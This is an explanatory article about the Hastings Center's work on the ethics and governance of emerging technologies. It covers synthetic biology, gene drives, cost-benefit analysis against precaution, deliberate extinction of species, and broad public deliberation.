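# The Hastings Center on governing new technologies, from synthetic biology to AI

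## What is the Hastings Center, and how did it come to study new technologies?

The Hastings Center for Bioethics, called the Hastings Center until 2025, is an independent, nonpartisan research institute in Garrison, New York. Its scholars study ethical questions in medicine, health care, science and technology. It is small, with revenue of about $5.7 million in 2025, and philanthropy typically supplies 45% of the total, according to its *Mission* page. Much of its work concerns patients, doctors and research subjects. Since the 2000s, some of its scholars, especially the philosopher Gregory Kaebnick, have also asked how a democracy should decide about emerging technologies, which are still taking shape and whose uses and effects nobody can yet predict with confidence.

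### Origins

The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center in 1969. In an essay for its fiftieth anniversary, Callahan recalled that it began on the second floor of his house in Hastings-on-Hudson, and that neither man had ever run an organization or raised money. He got the idea while writing a book on abortion in the library of the New York Academy of Medicine, where he browsed the medical magazines and kept noticing articles about new ethical problems. Many of these problems arose from dialysis machines and ventilators, which could keep people alive who would earlier have died. Doctors now had to decide who should get such treatment and when to stop it. The Center's first major project dealt with brain death, a question that rarely came up before machines could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working.

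The Center studied new technology from the start, but this was technology used in patient care. Its later work on organisms in the environment focused much more on public decisions than on individual consent, because people living near a release site cannot refuse an engineered mosquito the way a patient or family can refuse a ventilator.

### How the Center works

The Center works mainly through research projects that last several years. Parens and Kaebnick (2026), writing as Erik Parens retired after a long career at the Center, concede that there is no single Hastings method, but they describe a usual approach. A project leader gathers a fairly small working group from several disciplines, the members talk at length over several meetings, and most groups then produce a collection of essays. For a project on releasing gene drives into the wild, Kaebnick wanted the group to include conservation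 biologists, geneticists and ecologists as well as environmental ethicists and bioethicists. Leaders also look for people who disagree, from "techno-skeptics" to "techno-enthusiasts", and who have what Parens and Kaebnick call epistemic humility, the ability to recognize that their own framework influences which facts they see and which values they hold dear.

A project's organizers choose whom to invite, and that choice limits what the group can argue about. Callahan and his wife Sidney once ran a project on abortion that brought together women who were for and against abortion rights, and he was the only man in it. In the 1990s Parens helped to lead a project on the disability community's critique of prenatal genetic testing. He invited nobody who identified as pro-life, because he wanted to examine a disagreement among people who supported abortion rights.

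The projects have different aims. The Callahans sought only understanding, and nobody in their group changed sides. Other projects produce practical guidance, most famously the guidelines on ending life-sustaining treatment that the Center first published in 1987. According to the Center's *Our Research*, some groups try to reach full consensus and others do not. The essays often appear as a special report, a themed supplement to the Center's journal, the *Hastings Center Report*. The journal has six issues a year and carries peer-reviewed articles alongside commentaries, case studies and caregivers' stories, by writers with varied professions and political opinions.

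The Center has no legal power to approve a field trial, withhold a permit or bind a company. Its scholars advise and publish, and their work affects policy only when officials, judges or professionals take the advice. There is good evidence that some did in end-of-life care. The Center's 1987 guidelines were the first comprehensive consensus guidance on the subject, and they were cited in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*, the Supreme Court's 1990 case on refusing medical treatment. In biotechnology, the Center's scholars have usually given advice through testimony, briefings and seats on expert committees.

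### Three biotechnologies

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of organisms or biological parts with new functions. According to Technology Networks' *Sloan Foundation Supports Hastings Center Work on Ethical Issues in Synthetic Biology*, genetic engineers of the 1970s mostly moved genes from one organism to another, whereas synthetic biologists hope to write genetic recipes that the older methods could not produce. The hoped-for products include cheap biofuels and bacteria that seek out tumors, while the fears include new weapons.

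Gene editing means changing chosen stretches of an organism's DNA. Researchers adapted the best-known tool, CRISPR/Cas9, from bacteria in 2012. It pairs stretches of genetic material with a protein that cuts DNA at a target site, and scientists use the cut to disable a gene or insert a new one. Edited animals pass the change to their young through normal inheritance, so a few of them make little difference to a large wild population unless the edit helps them survive or breed.

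A gene drive removes that limit. It is a genetic change built to pass to more offspring than ordinary inheritance allows, so that it spreads through a wild population. An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and each copy normally has a 50% chance of passing to each offspring. With a drive, the offspring almost always receive the altered version, according to *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

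The difference compounds quickly. Suppose researchers release enough altered mosquitoes that 1% of the copies of a gene in a population are altered, and the alteration neither helps nor harms its carriers. Under ordinary inheritance, the altered share stays at about 1%. If the alteration is instead a perfect drive, a mosquito with even one altered copy passes it to all its offspring, so only mosquitoes with two unaltered copies can pass on the unaltered version. If the insects mate at random, the unaltered share in each generation is the square of the share in the one before, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.96. The altered share nearly doubles each generation at first, and it reaches 47% in the sixth and 92% in the eighth.

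Real drives may not spread as this arithmetic predicts, because carrying the drive may leave an animal with fewer fertile young, separate populations may rarely mix, and the species may evolve resistance. Laboratory work with CRISPR suggested that a drive could spread through nearly 100% of a population of yeast, fruit flies or mosquitoes. Yet in a 2015 experiment meant to spread genes against the malaria parasite through the mosquito *Anopheles stephensi*, some insects passed the drive on at only the ordinary rate. Another team that year built a drive that made females of a different malaria mosquito, *Anopheles gambiae*, sterile. The first approach would leave the mosquitoes in place but stop them carrying the parasite, while the second would reduce their numbers, conceivably to zero. In November 2026 SciDev.Net, a news service on science and development, reported in *Malaria control* that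 gene-drive research was nearing Africa and raising questions about who would control its risks, rules and use.

### Kaebnick and the sequence of projects

Kaebnick came to these subjects from the humanities, with a first degree in religion and a 1998 doctorate in philosophy from the University of Minnesota. His dissertation was about whether people can justify moral decisions, such as stopping medical treatment, without general rules. He kept this interest in particular cases in his later projects. By August 2026 he was a senior research scholar at the Center and co-editor of its journal, and he has also directed its research department. His main book is *Humans in Nature* (2014), about the value people place on nature and human nature.

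Work on that theme began before the work on synthetic biology. Kaebnick's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a project on public resistance to agricultural biotechnology, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded from 2001 to 2005. He took it over in its last months. From 2005 to 2008 he led another project, funded by the National Endowment for the Humanities, that compared how people appeal to "nature" when they oppose new biotechnologies and when they defend wild places.

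The Center next turned to synthetic biology. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, gave it $500,000 for a two-year project, as Nanowerk (2008) reported that December. Thomas Murray, then the Center's president, led the project with Kaebnick and Parens. The working group for the Center's *Ethical Issues in Synthetic Biology*, which began in 2009, included synthetic biologists, social scientists and theologians. A central question was whether making new organisms is objectionable in itself, apart from any harm it might do. In 2010 researchers announced the first self-replicating cell with a synthetic genome, and President Barack Obama asked his bioethics commission for a report. Kaebnick testified to a committee of the House of Representatives that May and spoke to the commission in July, and Murray spoke to the commission in November. Kaebnick and Murray's essay collection,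 *Synthetic Biology and Morality* (2013), came out of this work.

A second Sloan project ran from April 2011 to March 2014, under the same title with *Four Case Studies* added. It studied biofuels, amateur "do-it-yourself" biology, organisms released into the environment, and engineered microbes in the human body. Its working group also had to interpret two phrases in the presidential commission's advice, "prudent vigilance" and "responsible stewardship", which are easy to agree with but settle little until they are applied to a case. The project led to a 2014 special report, *Synthetic Future*.

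By then the question had moved from whether the technology was wrong in itself to how officials should assess it. The project *Values in Emerging Technology Impact Assessment*, funded by the National Science Foundation, examined the value judgments in risk assessment and in cost-benefit analysis, which compares policies by adding up their expected gains and losses, usually in money. The group tried these tools on well-defined cases in synthetic biology. In a May 2016 talk, *The Role of Formal Decision Making Tools*, Kaebnick (2016) asked what people mean when they speak of weighing the costs and benefits of an emerging technology. A special report followed in 2018.

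The topic of gene drives came from outside the center. The National Institutes of Health and its foundation asked the National Academies to study them, with support from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Kaebnick sat on the committee that wrote the study. When it was released in June 2016, the National Academies (2016) listed him under ethics and scientific integrity, alongside specialists in insects, ecological risk and biosecurity. The committee held that decisions about gene drives depend on values at every step, and it wanted rules from the start on how public engagement would inform those decisions.

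The Center's next project took up that demand. With another National Science Foundation grant, Kaebnick and the health-policy scholar Michael Gusmano led *Public Deliberation on Gene Editing in the Wild*, which asked when and how the wider public should deliberate about changing wild organisms and which produced a special report in 2021. Since August 2023 the same funder has supported *The Ethics of Deliberate Extinction*, led by Kaebnick and the biologist James Collins, who had been co-chair of the National Academies committee. This project shows the usual recipe at work on a hard case. Nineteen experts met at Arizona State University in May 2024 to discuss the New World screwworm (a fly whose larvae eat living flesh), malaria mosquitoes and rodents, as Australia's national science agency recounts in CSIRO's *The ethics of deliberate extinction explored in Science*. A joint essay in the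 journal *Science* followed in 2025. Its authors did take a position: wiping out a whole species on purpose "might occasionally be acceptable, but only extremely rarely", in the words that the Center quoted in *Should We Ever Genetically Edit a Species Out of Existence?*

The Center had also begun studying artificial intelligence in the meantime. In 2017 it cosponsored a conference on governing emerging technologies, where its adviser Wendell Wallach moderated the panels on AI, as the Center reported in *Governance of Emerging Technology Conference Features Hastings Center Experts* (2017).

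### A tradition without a doctrine

The people involved in this work do not agree enough to form a school of thought. The bibliography in Racine (2017), *Ethics of Emerging Technologies in the Life Sciences*, shows a range of views on synthetic biology alone. Kaebnick argued in 2009 that only possible consequences, such as environmental harm, are grounds for restricting research in the field, and that beliefs about the sacredness or intrinsic worth of nature are not. Murray was more interested in why the disputes are so hard to resolve. He thought that some of them are conflicts over identity, meaning people's core beliefs about their place in the world, rather than over interests. Parens and two colleagues doubted that the field needed its own bioethics and recommended familiar frameworks.

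Guest authors widen the range of views further. In the 2018 special report, *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Kaebnick and Gusmano put essays on cost-benefit analysis alongside a section of criticisms and alternatives. Contributors to the 2021 report disagreed about whether organizers should choose participants at random or give Indigenous people greater weight.

Kaebnick's emphasis has also shifted. At the 2017 conference he urged people who work on governance to take up questions about the human relationship to nature, and he worried that gene drives would later be used for small conveniences, such as getting rid of mosquitoes that merely bite. This need not contradict his 2009 view, since altering microbes in a laboratory leaves wild nature much as it was, while a gene drive is meant to change it. Still, there is no fixed Hastings position on nature, even in his work.

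"Tradition" here therefore means a set of recurring questions and a way of working on them, using mixed groups, detailed cases, and essays that present disagreements openly. Murray noticed the repetition early, in *Moral Issues Raised by Synthetic Biology Subject of Hastings Center Project* (2010), the press release about the first Sloan project. He said that the Center had met similar problems in nanotechnology and gene transfer, and that synthetic biology raised them more sharply.

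### Deciding before the effects are known

The projects share the problem that somebody has to decide whether to fund, test or release a new organism before anyone knows what it will do, and much of the missing knowledge comes only from using it. The National Academies committee found that, as of May 2016, nobody had carried out an ecological risk assessment for any organism with a gene drive. Its members feared that people would call for a release in a perceived crisis before ecologists understood the effects. They also saw a drawback to waiting, since a drive that stopped mosquitoes from transmitting dengue could save many lives. They concluded that the evidence did not support release but that the potential benefits justified laboratory research and highly controlled field trials.

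Trials in cages and greenhouses reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it, because a cage doesn't contain the whole food web or the neighboring populations that a drive might reach. A release may also be permanent. Scientists have proposed a "reversal drive", a second drive released to counter the first, but the committee warned that it might have unwanted effects of its own and might not fully repair the ecological damage. Engineered algae in a closed tank are biologically easier to stop, since the owner can shut the tank down. The obstacle would be economic, because once a company has built the plant and customers depend on the fuel, a regulator who reconsiders faces opponents who did not exist when the first permit was under review.

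## How should benefits, risks and values be weighed when the effects are uncertain?

Officials who must decide on a release before its effects are known often use cost-benefit analysis. Kaebnick and Gusmano call it the most widely used and most studied method of its kind in American government in *Making Policies about Emerging Technologies* (2018), the introduction to that year's special report. To add up a policy's gains and losses, an analyst lists the possible outcomes, estimates how likely each is, and gives each a value in money, often the amount people would pay to get or avoid it.

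A hypothetical mosquito release illustrates how uncertainty can affect a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose that releasing altered mosquitoes would prevent illness worth 100 units of money but might also damage the ecosystem, at a loss of 5,000. If the chance of that damage is 1%, the expected loss is 50 and the release has a net benefit of 50. But if ecologists can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%, the net ranges from +95 to -150, changing sign at 2%. An analyst who calculates correctly therefore still cannot tell the agency whether to go ahead.

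Some residents may also think that people should leave a wild species unaltered. That preference has no market price. If the analyst values it at 60, the release fails even when the chance of damage is 1%. Leaving it out has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. More field data would narrow the range of probabilities, but the analyst would still have to choose which of these values to use.

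In his 2016 talk, Kaebnick matched each argument for cost-benefit analysis with an objection. Supporters say that it represents the public's values without bias, but critics answer that market prices give richer people more influence. Supporters also say that outsiders can check the reasoning, while critics say that only experts can follow the calculations. To the claim that analysts can carry it out step by step, critics reply that much of the necessary information is missing. People who favor "weighing costs and benefits" can also mean very different procedures, which Kaebnick described using a scale from the legal scholar Amy Sinden. At the informal end, an official describes the outcomes of a single proposal in words and argues for a conclusion. At the formal end, an analyst puts a price on every potential outcome of many alternatives and looks for the point where another dollar of cost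 brings exactly a dollar of benefit.

### The dispute in the 2018 report

In *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Emerging Technologies* (2018), Brian Mannix of George Washington University called benefit-cost analysis a "normative science", a phrase he admitted is an oxymoron. He argued that it is still often the best available way for a society to make choices on which its members disagree. The Center summarized his position as a defense of a largely objective way to identify the public's values.

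Mannix also worried about the burden of proof. Analysts developed the method to judge government actions, but when a government must approve a private product before anyone may use it, they end up judging the product. Regulators are then tempted to make the innovator prove that the product will bring a net benefit to society, and Mannix argued that this shift has serious economic costs. He thought that most of the time a government does best not to steer an emerging technology at all.

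Adam Finkel, then at the University of Pennsylvania Law School, replied that analysts cannot avoid making value judgments and usually hide them. According to the Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments*, his essay covers 65 such judgments and gives at least one alternative for each. Finkel (2016) gave examples in *Disinfecting Cost-Benefit Analysis of Hidden Value-Laden Constraints*, a talk at the same conference as Kaebnick's. Analysts generally rate a one-in-100,000 risk faced by 200,000 people as worse than a one-in-100 risk faced by 199 people, because they expect 2 deaths in the larger group and 1.99 in the smaller. Yet each person in the smaller group faces a risk a thousand times greater, and many people would help that group first. Analysts also sometimes round risks below one in a million down to zero but count equally tiny costs in full, so a charge of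 $6 each to 300 million people counts as $1.8 billion.

Finkel applied the same scrutiny to a hypothetical decision to release modified mosquitoes in Florida against the Zika virus. An official who approves the release because "benefits exceed costs" has already decided to count current residents of the United States, to measure their gains in years of life, and to accept a policy that might leave most individuals worse off as long as the total rises. The official has also chosen an alternative to compare the release with, such as doing nothing or using the best existing method of mosquito control.

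These examples make it hard to call the method objective in any strong sense. Finkel still wanted to keep it, but he wanted analysts to state where each judgment enters and why. In its press release on the special report, the Hastings Center quoted him as calling this transparency "the only productive path forward". But transparency does not tell an official which choices to make, and with 65 decisions and at least two options for each, an analyst could produce more answers than anyone could read.

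Other contributors doubted that a single total was enough to weigh benefits against risks. Sinden argued that the uncertainties of synthetic biology make cost-benefit analysis unworkable, and she preferred scenario analysis, in which a group works through several possible long-term futures. Stephen Aldrich thought such scenarios could supply the inputs that cost-benefit analysts lack. Adam Oliver, a behavioral economist, asked how officials should treat the common dislike of uncertainty. In the mosquito example, many people might refuse the release even with an expected gain of 50. An economist could treat that refusal as an error or as a preference that a democracy should respect.

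The most developed alternative to cost-benefit analysis was multicriteria mapping, which Andrew Stirling and Josie Coburn of the University of Sussex proposed in *From CBA to precautionary appraisal*. Participants with different outlooks choose the criteria that matter to them, give each of several options a pessimistic and an optimistic score, and then weight the criteria. For malaria, the options might include bed nets and vaccines as well as an altered mosquito. The researchers map where the participants' rankings agree and where they differ, but somebody still has to decide what to do when they differ. Comparing several options guards against a fault that Stirling and Coburn saw in ordinary policy analysis, which in their view tends to serve vested interests by narrowing the list of options. They offered mapping as a counterexample to the claim that cost-benefit analysis is the only workable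 choice, not as a cure-all.

In their closing essay, Kaebnick and Gusmano declined to choose between cost-benefit analysis and precaution. They argued that both, properly understood, can improve policy analysis, and that precaution concerns how people think about a decision more than which decision they reach. Kaebnick described precaution as "a bit of public second-guessing" in which officials pause to look further ahead, consider alternatives to the proposal, and take in a wider range of values. This is a much weaker doctrine than the one Mannix attacked, and an official who followed it could still approve the mosquitoes.

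### Precaution with off ramps

Kaebnick had worked out this view two years earlier with seven other members and staff of the National Academies committee on gene drives. In *Technology Governance*, published in *Science* in November 2016, Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues challenged the objection that precaution expresses panic and blocks useful science. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had written of "risk panics", and groups such as Friends of the Earth had strengthened the critics' case by using precaution to demand moratoria.

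The authors replied that precaution comes in stricter and looser forms. Every version has a reason to suspect harm, a reason to think the effects are uncertain, and a recommendation based on both. If any uncertainty is enough to trigger a ban, precaution does make impossible demands, because some uncertainty always remains. The committee's triggers were narrower. They included the possibilities that a drive might have unwanted effects on an ecosystem and that different publics might disagree about which effects are unwanted.

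The committee's recommendations were also milder than a ban. Anyone proposing a release would have to address the value questions it raises, engage the relevant publics, test in phases, and carry out an ecological risk assessment, which traces how a release could cause harm and estimates how likely that harm is. The authors described the result as a route with "off ramps rather than barricades", though they expected these conditions to stop some releases.

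They conceded that fear probably explains some precautionary policies. But they pointed to an opposite feeling, the "innovation thrill" of engineering a living system, which could push scientists to move from the laboratory to the field too soon. They thought neither feeling was a good basis for policy.

The article also explains why better probability estimates would not be enough. It distinguishes uncertainty about how likely an outcome is from "ambiguity", which is uncertainty about how to describe and value outcomes, and from "ignorance", which is uncertainty about which outcomes are possible. In the invented release, the range from 0.1% to 5% reflects uncertainty about probability, and the missing price for an unaltered species is an example of ambiguity. An example of ignorance would be failing to foresee a kind of damage nobody had listed.

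These claims express what a reader might call humility, though neither this article nor the 2025 *Science* paper on extinction uses the word. Parens and Kaebnick do ask for epistemic humility, but from the members of a working group. When Kaebnick writes about technologies, he makes the related point that experts may be missing or undervaluing outcomes, and he concludes that they should proceed in steps and listen to people outside their field.

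The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who develops gene drives, accepted the main argument. In *Precaution*, Esvelt (2017) added that it left out open research, which he thought would make the work safer and faster.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Benefit-Cost Analysis & Emerging Technologies* (2018) reports the warning in Mannix's essay against precaution that requires developers to demonstrate safety before anyone can use their product. A harder objection to the committee's conditions follows from this warning. The conditions raise the standard of proof for developers, and people continue to catch malaria while developers gather that proof.

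Whether the delay is worth it depends on what a trial can reveal. Suppose, in the invented case, that the chance of the 5,000 loss is either 0.1% or 5%, and that experts think the two equally likely. The average chance is 2.55%, so an immediate release has an expected net of -27.5. If a trial could show which figure is right, half the time the agency would go ahead and expect +95, and half the time it would stop and get zero. The plan with a trial is therefore worth 47.5 on average, minus the trial's expense and the harm from illness that the delay allows. If these total less than 47.5, a cost-benefit analyst would recommend the precautionary course. This supports the editors' view that the two approaches can work together, but only where a trial can reveal the danger without causing it.

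### The staged path for gene drives

The National Academies committee adapted its five-phase testing path from the World Health Organization's 2014 guidance on modified mosquitoes. The means of stopping become less effective in later phases.

| Phase | What researchers do | How they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Set goals, thresholds for success and plans for containment | Drop the plan |
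| 1. Laboratory | Test the drive in small cages, greenhouses or tanks | Destroy the organisms |
| 2. Field research | Test it in large outdoor cages or isolated places such as islands | Trap the organisms or poison them |
| 3. Staged release | Release the organisms into the open in a series of steps | Cancel later releases, though the drive will probably persist |
| 4. Surveillance | Check whether the intended effects last and watch for others | Change the program or try a reversal drive, which researchers had tested only in laboratories |

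Researchers, regulators and others agree on the thresholds in phase 0, before anyone has results to defend. In the committee's hypothetical example, more than 95% of the target species should take up the gene drive, the target population should fall by more than 60% within a year of release, and interbreeding with related species should stay below 1% over ten generations. The committee called its example decision tree for the early laboratory work "go/no-go". Later moves between phases depend on "milestones and decision points" and may also need approval from regulators and local communities. Researchers can also repeat an earlier phase when new findings make that necessary.

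Most of the sample thresholds concern whether the gene drive works and whether health workers can deploy it cheaply. Only the limit on interbreeding deals directly with other species, and none sets a minimum level of public support. The list was only an illustration. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledged that the committee had set requirements for the process and left the substantive standards to be decided case by case. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to the complaint that precaution is too vague to guide anyone, because two agencies could follow the same steps and set very different limits.

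The larger weakness is in the step from phase 2 to phase 3. A drug company can withdraw a drug after a bad trial, but a gene drive is designed to spread. The National Academies committee itself noted that gene drives fit poorly with rules based on containment. The last dependable chance to stop an ordinary drive therefore comes before its first open release, when researchers still know little about its effects on a whole ecosystem. Researchers have been trying to build drives that die out after some generations, which would allow a later stopping point.

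Mannix and his colleagues later addressed irreversible change within cost-benefit analysis. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* (Dudley, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) treats irreversible change as one feature of a distinct set of policy problems, along with effects so widespread that only a global response may make sense.

### How much should the value of nature count?

The unaltered species in the invented example had no price, and some critics would say it should have none. They argue that "nature" is too confused an idea to support a moral claim. In 1982 a presidential commission described the problem: if nature means whatever obeys the laws of nature, then everything people do is natural and they cannot harm it, but if it means whatever is free of human interference, then everything they do is unnatural. Neither definition helps to tell a good intervention from a bad one.

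In the Hastings Center's *Nature, Human Nature, and Biotechnology*, Kaebnick leaves the idea of what is natural somewhat vague. A place can be more or less free of human control, and a national park is clearly more natural than a factory even though people manage both. Some cases are harder, and in his book he asks whether the tallgrass prairie is natural, given that people maintain it by regularly setting fires. But the concept of informed consent also has unclear boundaries, and doctors still rely on it.

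Kaebnick is similarly modest about why nature matters. He suggests only that people value it for its own sake and not merely for its uses. Some environmental philosophers hold that nature has value whatever anyone thinks of it, which is difficult to prove. There may be no further argument for valuing nature for its own sake, but Kaebnick points out that there may be none for valuing happiness either.

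He concludes from this that officials may take into account citizens' views about nature, which are part of many people's outlook and seem no less reasonable than their other philosophical or religious beliefs. But many other citizens do not share these views, and governments are usually reluctant to enforce moral ideals. For example, no law requires people to be kind. He therefore argues that policy should "carve out room" for people to live by their own values. The Hastings Center's announcement of *Humans in Nature* (2014) illustrates this idea with genetically modified food, where a label lets shoppers avoid the product without forcing anyone else to.

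Leaving the decision to individuals works well for food, because each shopper can choose separately, but it works badly for gene drives. A community cannot both alter its mosquitoes and leave them alone, so one side has to live with the other's decision. American law already imposes some decisions of this kind, such as protecting endangered species at the expense of other social benefits. For gene drives, Kaebnick points to public deliberation as a way for citizens to judge proposals together.

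The 2014 special report applied these questions to synthetic biology. In *How Can We Best Think about an Emerging Technology?*, Kaebnick, Gusmano and Murray (2014) set out their own thinking and printed nine commentaries, some of which disagreed with them. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Mark Bedau gave reasons for precaution in thinking about the consequences. Jane Calvert (2014), who studies science and technology at the University of Edinburgh, proposed that people discuss the motives and purposes behind an emerging technology instead of trying to analyze its risks and benefits, since nobody can predict how it will turn out.

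Under her proposal, an agency would ask who is promoting the mosquito release, what they hope to achieve, and why they chose to alter an insect when they could have paid for clinics. People can discuss these questions without scientific training and before there is any ecological data, which Calvert saw as a solid reason for involving the public. But a release with a good purpose could still be unsafe, so somebody would still have to estimate what the insects might do.

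### Driving a species extinct on purpose

When the Center's experts discussed the screwworm, mosquito and rodent cases in 2024, they applied these ideas without a formula. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked when people might justifiably wipe out a species and reached a different answer in each case.

The New World screwworm came closest to meeting their standard. Its larvae cause infections that often kill the host animal. Governments cleared it from North America by releasing vast numbers of flies sterilized with radiation, so that wild females mate without producing young. The same method had cleared Central America until a recent resurgence, but it is probably too expensive for most of South America. Scientists have since engineered a strain whose female larvae die unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. Breeders can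 use it to raise only males, which lowers the cost, and a gene drive might one day spread the trait through the wild population. The screwworm may have some value simply as a species, but that claim is contested, and its disappearance from North America has had no known major effect on the environment. Most of the authors found the case for full extinction compelling.

*Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes do far more harm to people than the screwworm does. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year by the paper's figure, and the authors granted that the argument for extinction is arguably stronger for the mosquitoes. They still did not endorse it, because eliminating the screwworm is the only way to end the suffering it causes, while health workers can attack the malaria parasite directly with bed nets, better health care, vaccines and perhaps a drive that stops mosquitoes from carrying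 it.

The third case was the house mouse and two species of rat, which threaten native birds on islands. A gene drive could remove them more humanely than poison, but the authors ruled out even local extinction if it carried more than a negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide.

In the Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, four members of a group that had considered deliberate extinction explained why they would accept it so rarely. They said the moral case must be very strong and economic interest alone would never be enough. In the case of the screwworm, the suffering of domestic animals had moved the group most.

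The availability of another remedy mattered more in these cases than the size of the harm, which alone would have made the mosquito the first candidate for extinction. Stirling and Coburn's method would suggest the same priority, and a careful cost-benefit analyst would also compare extinction with the next best option. The argument about mosquitoes therefore depends on how good the alternatives are. The authors noted that malaria's toll had been growing, and that gene drives to suppress mosquitoes locally and temporarily might prove necessary in Africa.

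They also questioned their own intuitions. Their willingness to give up the screwworm might partly reflect a dislike of parasites, or an old habit of ranking some species below others. Few people have objected to the radiation method, although it also works by altering the flies' genes. This makes it harder to explain why genetic engineering for the same purpose should be worse.

The authors offered no universal criteria, and they insisted that inaction needs justifying as much as action does. For most releases, they gave local people, and Indigenous peoples in particular, the leading role. Full extinction complicates that, because people far from a species' range also claim a stake in its survival. Communities in the Global South, however, have a strong claim to the same freedom over their environment that richer countries have long enjoyed. The authors found both arguments powerful and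 did not say which should prevail.

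## When does a new technology call for broad public deliberation?

Supporters and opponents of gene editing in the wild generally agree that local residents should be able to influence a release and to refuse it. But people who live far from a species may also have a stake in its survival, and a town meeting near the release site gives them no way to act on it. In *Does Gene Editing in the Wild Require Broad Public Deliberation?* (2021), Kaebnick considered the less settled question of whether a regional, national or international public should deliberate as well. The essay is part of *Gene Editing in the Wild*, a special report that Gusmano, Kaebnick and colleagues edited (2021).

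### What counts

Kaebnick took his definition of broad public deliberation from the political scientist James Fishkin, who defines deliberative democracy as citizens shaping policy by deliberating about it themselves. A whole citizenry could do this in principle, but organizers usually bring together a "microcosm", a small group that stands in for everyone else. Fishkin judges such a group by how well it represents the citizenry, how well its members deliberate, and how much they affect policy.

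These tests rule out much of what people call public engagement. A panel of mostly scholars, officials or interested parties does not represent the public, so a Hastings working group would fail the tests however varied its members. A referendum reaches every voter but does not require voters to deliberate. Agencies that inform the public and collect its views may start a real discussion, but that discussion typically has too little effect on policy to count as democratic.

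Kaebnick's examples of partial success both come from reproductive medicine. A federal ethics board sought the public's views before it reported on in vitro fertilization in 1979, but it did not organize structured deliberation. Britain's fertility regulator came closer by holding a series of public workshops while it prepared its 2013 advice on mitochondrial replacement, a technique for preventing certain inherited diseases.

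He also assumed that deliberation would add to the work of legislatures and agencies, not replace it. Some theorists want the public to have a larger role. Benjamin Barber, for example, argued that a strong democracy needs citizens who control policy decisions directly.

### Why gene editing in the wild qualifies

Deliberation can improve understanding, bring more values into consideration and give affected people a say in the decision. Those benefits would apply to almost any policy, so Kaebnick looked for reasons specific to editing wild organisms.

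He began with the shared environment. Americans who will never see California's redwoods arguably still have a stake in them, and people around the world have called for limits on the ivory trade to save African elephants. But importance alone is not enough reason for public deliberation. Trade, labor and education matter a great deal, yet draw fewer calls for it. Gene editing differs, he argued, because society seems unlikely to handle the questions it raises well without a structured process.

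One reason for public deliberation is that the questions are new and morally unclear. People disagree about whether altering a species can be a way of preserving nature, and about whether officials should put a price on what might be lost. Regulators tend to concentrate on tangible risks and give little weight to concerns about the human relationship to nature. Politicians have little incentive to correct this, because voters feel the effects of health care or labor policy more directly. Kaebnick thought that both promoters and opponents had arguably spread disinformation, which makes opinions gathered through referenda or comment periods unreliable.

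The case for deliberation weakens if any of these conditions does. Kaebnick compared a common mustard plant, given firefly genes so that it glows faintly in the dark, with a mosquito whose gene drive would suppress its own species. The plant is a fairly simple case, and people may have fewer qualms about altering plants than animals. The mosquito's drive may be hard to contain, and deciding whether to use it means weighing the fate of a wild species against human health. The case for deliberation would be weaker if the drive were limited to one small population than if it were aimed at the whole species. The need for deliberation could also shrink over time if regulators assessed risks more thoroughly and earned more trust.

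Kaebnick did not rule out broad deliberation for the mustard plant, because he thought nobody could yet reliably tell which proposals need it. A gene drive designed to stay local might escape, one designed to spread might prove limited, and an organism with no drive at all can be invasive. Any approved release would also set a precedent, after which people would argue about how to use the technology rather than whether to use it. According to the Hastings Center, the project team similarly found that it could not easily exclude any kind of proposal from broad deliberation.

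### Objections and a soft requirement

Kaebnick discussed the case against his own proposal at length. Deliberation is slow and expensive, and it may not clarify anything. Theorists disagree about how to conduct it and whether its results should inform policy or constrain it, so there is no agreed way to tell when a deliberation has succeeded. He also conceded that the human relationship to nature is arguably not a central concern of a liberal state, unlike the freedom and equality of citizens. On that view, deliberation would improve a democracy without being essential to it. Delay also causes harm, because malaria continues to kill people and island species continue to die out.

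He proposed that citizens work out general guidance rather than rule on each release. They would consider questions such as whether eliminating a species calls for different treatment from altering one, and how to weigh concern for nature against public health. They would need to consider as wide a range of examples as possible, because an island rat and a glowing plant raise different worries. Regulators could then handle most releases without another national deliberation, although people near each site would still need their own.

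Kaebnick also suggested that organizers could ask a wider question, such as how best to fight a disease, so that participants compare gene editing with the alternatives. Some people make that comparison without much prompting. For *The synthetic biology puzzle*, Starkbaum, Braun and Dabrock (2015) held nine focus groups with 69 people in Austria and Germany. Participants questioned whether synthetic biology was necessary in 33 coded passages about algae for fuel and 17 about viruses to control crop pests, but in only 6 about a malaria drug. The groups met for about 90 minutes and had no way to influence policy, so they would not pass Fishkin's tests. Still, the results suggest that a narrow question would leave out something people want to discuss.

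Kaebnick concluded that broad public deliberation is "highly desirable" but "not flatly mandatory", which he called a soft requirement. He rejected a moratorium on releases until the public has deliberated. If nobody can say what a completed deliberation looks like, requiring one could amount to a ban. He did require developers to carry out their research in stages and in the open, so that the public has time to notice it. He thought the developers of a blight-resistant American chestnut were following a similar course.

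The soft requirement does not seem to bind anyone. Kaebnick listed several possible hosts for a deliberation, including a new agency and private groups, but gave none of them the duty to hold one, so a developer who proceeds without one breaks no rule. A regulator can write staging and openness into a permit, but a company can satisfy that permit without any citizens meeting. The requirement could have more force if the agency had to either obtain public guidance before the first open release or explain in writing why it went ahead without it. American agencies may not be ready even for that. In the same special report, Karen Maschke and Michael Gusmano found that some of them may be able to use deliberation, while Jennifer Kuzma argued that a meaningful public role would require significant changes in policy, institutions and attitudes.

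Kaebnick's point about precedent makes his soft requirement for public deliberation harder to defend. If the first approved release partly settles whether to use the technology at all, deliberation afterward comes too late for the question he most wanted the public to consider. Kaebnick left the requirement equally soft throughout, but it needs to be firmest just before the first release.

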